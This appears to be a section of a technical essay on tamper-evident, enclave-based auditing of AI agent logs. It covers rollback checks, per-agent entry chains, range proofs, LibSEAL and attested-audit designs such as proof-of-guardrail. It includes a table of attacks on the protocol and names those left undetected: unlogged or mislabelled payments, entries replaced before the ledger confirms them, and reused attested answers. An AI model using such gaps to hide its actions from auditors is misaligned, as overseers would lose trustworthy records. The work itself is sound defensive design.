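As with logs that close daily, the first entry of April's log should contain the final hash of March's. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a system for recording AI policy decisions. It also links each period of its log to the previous one, but it has no witnesses and its readers don't exchange log heads.

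### Repeated audits of the same log

The audit enclave keeps no state after it stops, so the auditor has to save the last head and send it with the next query. The enclave then checks the ledger's head against it. While the ledger works, this check is redundant, because the ledger's head can never go backwards. The check matters if the ledger loses most of its machines and the operator asks for a new ledger that starts from a saved copy, which may be out of date.

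If the copy ended at entry 1,100 and the auditor accepted the new ledger's identity without sending an old head, the enclave would approve the shorter log. If the auditor sent the head from 27 March, the enclave would refuse, because that head is at entry 1,120. A copy that ended at entry 1,149 would still pass this check, so the auditor should collect heads much more often than it runs queries.

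Auditors of the same log should share the heads they have saved and send the enclave the newest. The closing head is worth keeping longest, because an auditor who has saved the head for entry 1,201 can run new queries about March years later, even if the ledger no longer exists, as long as the operator still has the entries.

### Loading one agent's entries from a shared log

The payment agent's log is small enough for the enclave to load in full. The 200 busy agents that share a log write about 268 million entries in March, which take up 137 gigabytes at 512 bytes each. One agent's share is 1.34 million entries, or about 0.7 gigabytes. If the operator selects that agent's entries, inclusion proofs cannot show that none are missing, and the proofs would take up 1.2 gigabytes, more than the entries.

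One solution is to number each agent's entries separately, as CORDE does for each user's declarations. The closing record then lists the number of entries and the last hash of each agent's own chain, which takes about 8 kilobytes for 200 agents. The enclave checks one inclusion proof for the closing record, recomputes the agent's chain, and accepts the selection only if every number from 1 to 1,339,200 appears and the last hash matches the one in the closing record.

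The agent's software should assign these numbers before it sends the entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured what happens when several programs write to one log file at the same time. With two writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error, and with eight, 31.32% did. If the log assigned the numbers on arrival, the surviving records would be numbered consecutively and the loss would not show. The same tests also left damaged lines that a reader skipped silently, which is why the pseudocode ends the audit at a malformed entry.

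Range proofs can cover selections that nobody planned in advance. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents eLSM, a database that runs in an enclave and keeps its records outside. It collects new records in memory, writes them to disk in sorted groups called levels, and periodically merges small levels into larger ones. Each level has its own Merkle tree, whose root stays in the enclave.

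Suppose a level holds records with the keys A, T, Y and Z. If a program asks for B, the untrusted storage must return A and T with their proofs. The proofs show that A and T are neighbours in the sorted tree, so there is no B between them. If the program asks for all keys from S to U, the storage must return T, which lies in the range, and its neighbours A and Y. Tang and colleagues' example of this query supplies A only as a hash, which is not enough because the hidden record could have the key S.

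An agent log sorted by agent and entry number would work the same way. To select agent 17, the enclave receives all of agent 17's entries, the last entry of agent 16 and the first of agent 18. The proof for one level needs at most about 56 hashes, or 1.8 kilobytes. The enclave must check every level, because recent entries may not yet have moved to the larger ones. Tang and colleagues add a monotonic counter to protect against rollback. A logging enclave could instead include the roots of all levels in the head it sends to the ledger. eLSM took 1.5 to 4 times as long per operation as the same database without protection.

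Range proofs work only for the fields the database is sorted by. If the auditor wants all payments to one supplier and the log is sorted by agent, the enclave has to read the whole month and select the payments itself. If the month's log is 137 gigabytes, hashing it at a gigabyte a second takes a little over two minutes.

### The March attacks against the protocol

| Attack | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
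| Rollback to entry 1,100 | Caught in step 3 | The ledger's head covers 1,201 entries |
| Truncation after entry 1,149 | Caught in step 3 | The ledger's head covers 1,201 entries |
| February's log submitted as March's | Caught in step 3 | Its hashes do not lead to the head under March's label |
| Answer from 27 March sent again | Caught in step 8 | The report data does not cover the new nonce |
| Split view within one ledger | Caught in step 3 | The ledger holds only one head for each position |
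| Split view with a second ledger | Caught in step 2 or 8 | The log identity differs from the one the auditor recorded |
| Question answered before the month ends | Caught in step 5 | No entry is dated 1 April or later |
| Payment never logged | Not caught | The head correctly covers a log without the payment |
| Payment logged as a database lookup | Not caught | The logging enclave recorded what the agent's software told it |
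| Entry replaced before its head reaches the ledger | Not caught | The ledger never received the original head |

The last attack fails if no payment goes out until the ledger has confirmed the head. Detecting unlogged and mislabelled payments requires a record from a second party, such as the bank. The enclave can load the bank's signed record and compare it with the log without showing the auditor either one. The bank's record needs the same checks as the log, because the operator could supply an old or shortened statement. The report data should also include the record's hash.

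### LibSEAL, a precedent from 2018

In *LibSEAL* (2018), Aublin, Kelbert and colleagues showed that an enclave could keep an audit log and answer queries about it with moderate overhead. They wanted customers of services such as code hosting and file storage to be able to prove that the provider had lost or corrupted data.

LibSEAL replaces a web server's library for TLS, the encryption protocol for web connections. The encrypted connection ends inside an SGX enclave, so every request and response passes through the enclave. For each service, a module of 300 to 450 lines extracts the facts that an audit needs and stores them in a database inside the enclave. A provider could bypass the log by installing an ordinary TLS library, so LibSEAL releases the private key for the server's certificate only to an attested enclave. Customers would notice a server without that certificate.

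The enclave links all records in a hash chain, signs them and writes them to disk after every request. It also uses ROTE's protocol to increment a counter kept by a group of 3f + 1 machines, which can tolerate f malicious ones.

Audit questions are ordinary database queries in the language SQL that look for violations of a rule. One rule for Git, a system that stores versions of source code, requires the server to report the newest version of each branch that any customer uploaded. Git's own hash chain does not protect this information, so a server could point users to an old version. Another rule requires the server to list every branch that still exists. In the same style, the March query would be:

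```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM payments p
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM approvals a
    WHERE a.payment = p.id AND a.amount = p.amount
    AND a.entry < p.entry);
```

In tests, LibSEAL reduced the throughput of a Git service by 14%, from 491 to 425 requests a second. Running the TLS software in the enclave accounted for 4 percentage points of this, logging in memory for another 4 and writing the log to disk for the rest. The throughput of a document-editing service fell by 13%. Checking the rules and deleting old records took 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds per check at the best interval. A similar enclave around an agent's connections would therefore add little time to model calls, which take seconds.

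LibSEAL protects less against a dishonest operator than the protocol above. Aublin and colleagues assume a provider that is "imperfect and selfish" but not actively malicious, and they expect the provider to run the counter machines. When LibSEAL deletes old records, it recomputes the hashes of those that remain, so an auditor can no longer connect an old head to the new log. A customer can ask for a new check but normally receives the result of the latest one, which may predate the newest requests.

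The protections are also optional. The lsds research group's published code, *LibSEAL*, has separate compile-time settings that turn on the hashes, the signatures and the counter. An auditor has to check that the enclave's measurement matches that of a build with all three turned on.

### Input checks in recent attested audits

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applied the idea to AI safety tests. Auditors and model providers load a model, the test code and the test data into an enclave, which publishes attested scores in a public registry. The parties choose these fixed inputs together, so truncation is not a concern. Later designs take material from one interested party and check it in different ways.

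| Design | What it checks about the input | What this leaves open for an agent log |
|---|---|---|
| Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* | Each file must match a list of hashes signed at the start | The audited party writes the list and can leave out or replace files beforehand |
| Grant evaluation | The text must match hashes that the agency recorded before the enclave received it | The agency's own software records these hashes |
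| Proof-of-guardrail | The quote covers the prompt and response, or only the response | An old response can pass as a new one |
| Imamura's attestable audit | The audited source code must match the program now running | A log has no running program that fixes its contents |
| LibSEAL | The enclave records the input itself | The provider runs the counter machines |

In Rowstron's design, the enclave aborts the audit if a file changes after the start or if a file that the operator hid from a search turns up by another route. An operator that supplied the March backup from entry 1,100 would pass both checks, because the signed list would describe the backup. The design could close this gap by requiring the list's hash to match a head from a ledger. Another weakness is that the audited party must countersign each verdict before the enclave issues its attestation, so it can read an unfavourable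 verdict and end the session. Rowstron tested the protocol with a simulated enclave.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* calls the corresponding threat "input silencing", in which the agency removes part of an application before the model reads it. Its signed record contains hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and its output, along with a timestamp from an outside authority. The defence relies on the agency's logging system outside the enclave, but an applicant who kept the original file could still hash it and expose a substitution. For an agent's log, the auditor needs a ledger or a second writer to provide that independent check.

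*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can prove that a public safety filter checked an agent's response. The quote normally covers a hash of the prompt and the response, but the version the researchers built into the OpenClaw agent leaves out the prompt. In their demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the agent attests its answer, which begins with "No". The developer could attach the same attested answer to another user's question. In the researchers' tests, verification caught all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 to the attestation and all 100 to the response, but they did not test the reuse of a genuine response. Including a nonce from the user in the quote would prevent this reuse. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking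 it about 5, which is fast enough for an auditor to request a new one for every answer.

Imamura's design comes closest to the log protocol. The report data is a hash of the source code's hash, the build settings, any additional input, the audit's configuration and the verdict. A second enclave compiles the same source and attests the measurement of the resulting program. The verifier checks that the running program has this measurement, so the operator cannot present an audit of different code as an audit of the running program. The certificate contains no nonce because a verdict on fixed source code does not go out of date. A log grows every day, so its audit also needs a fresh head and a nonce.
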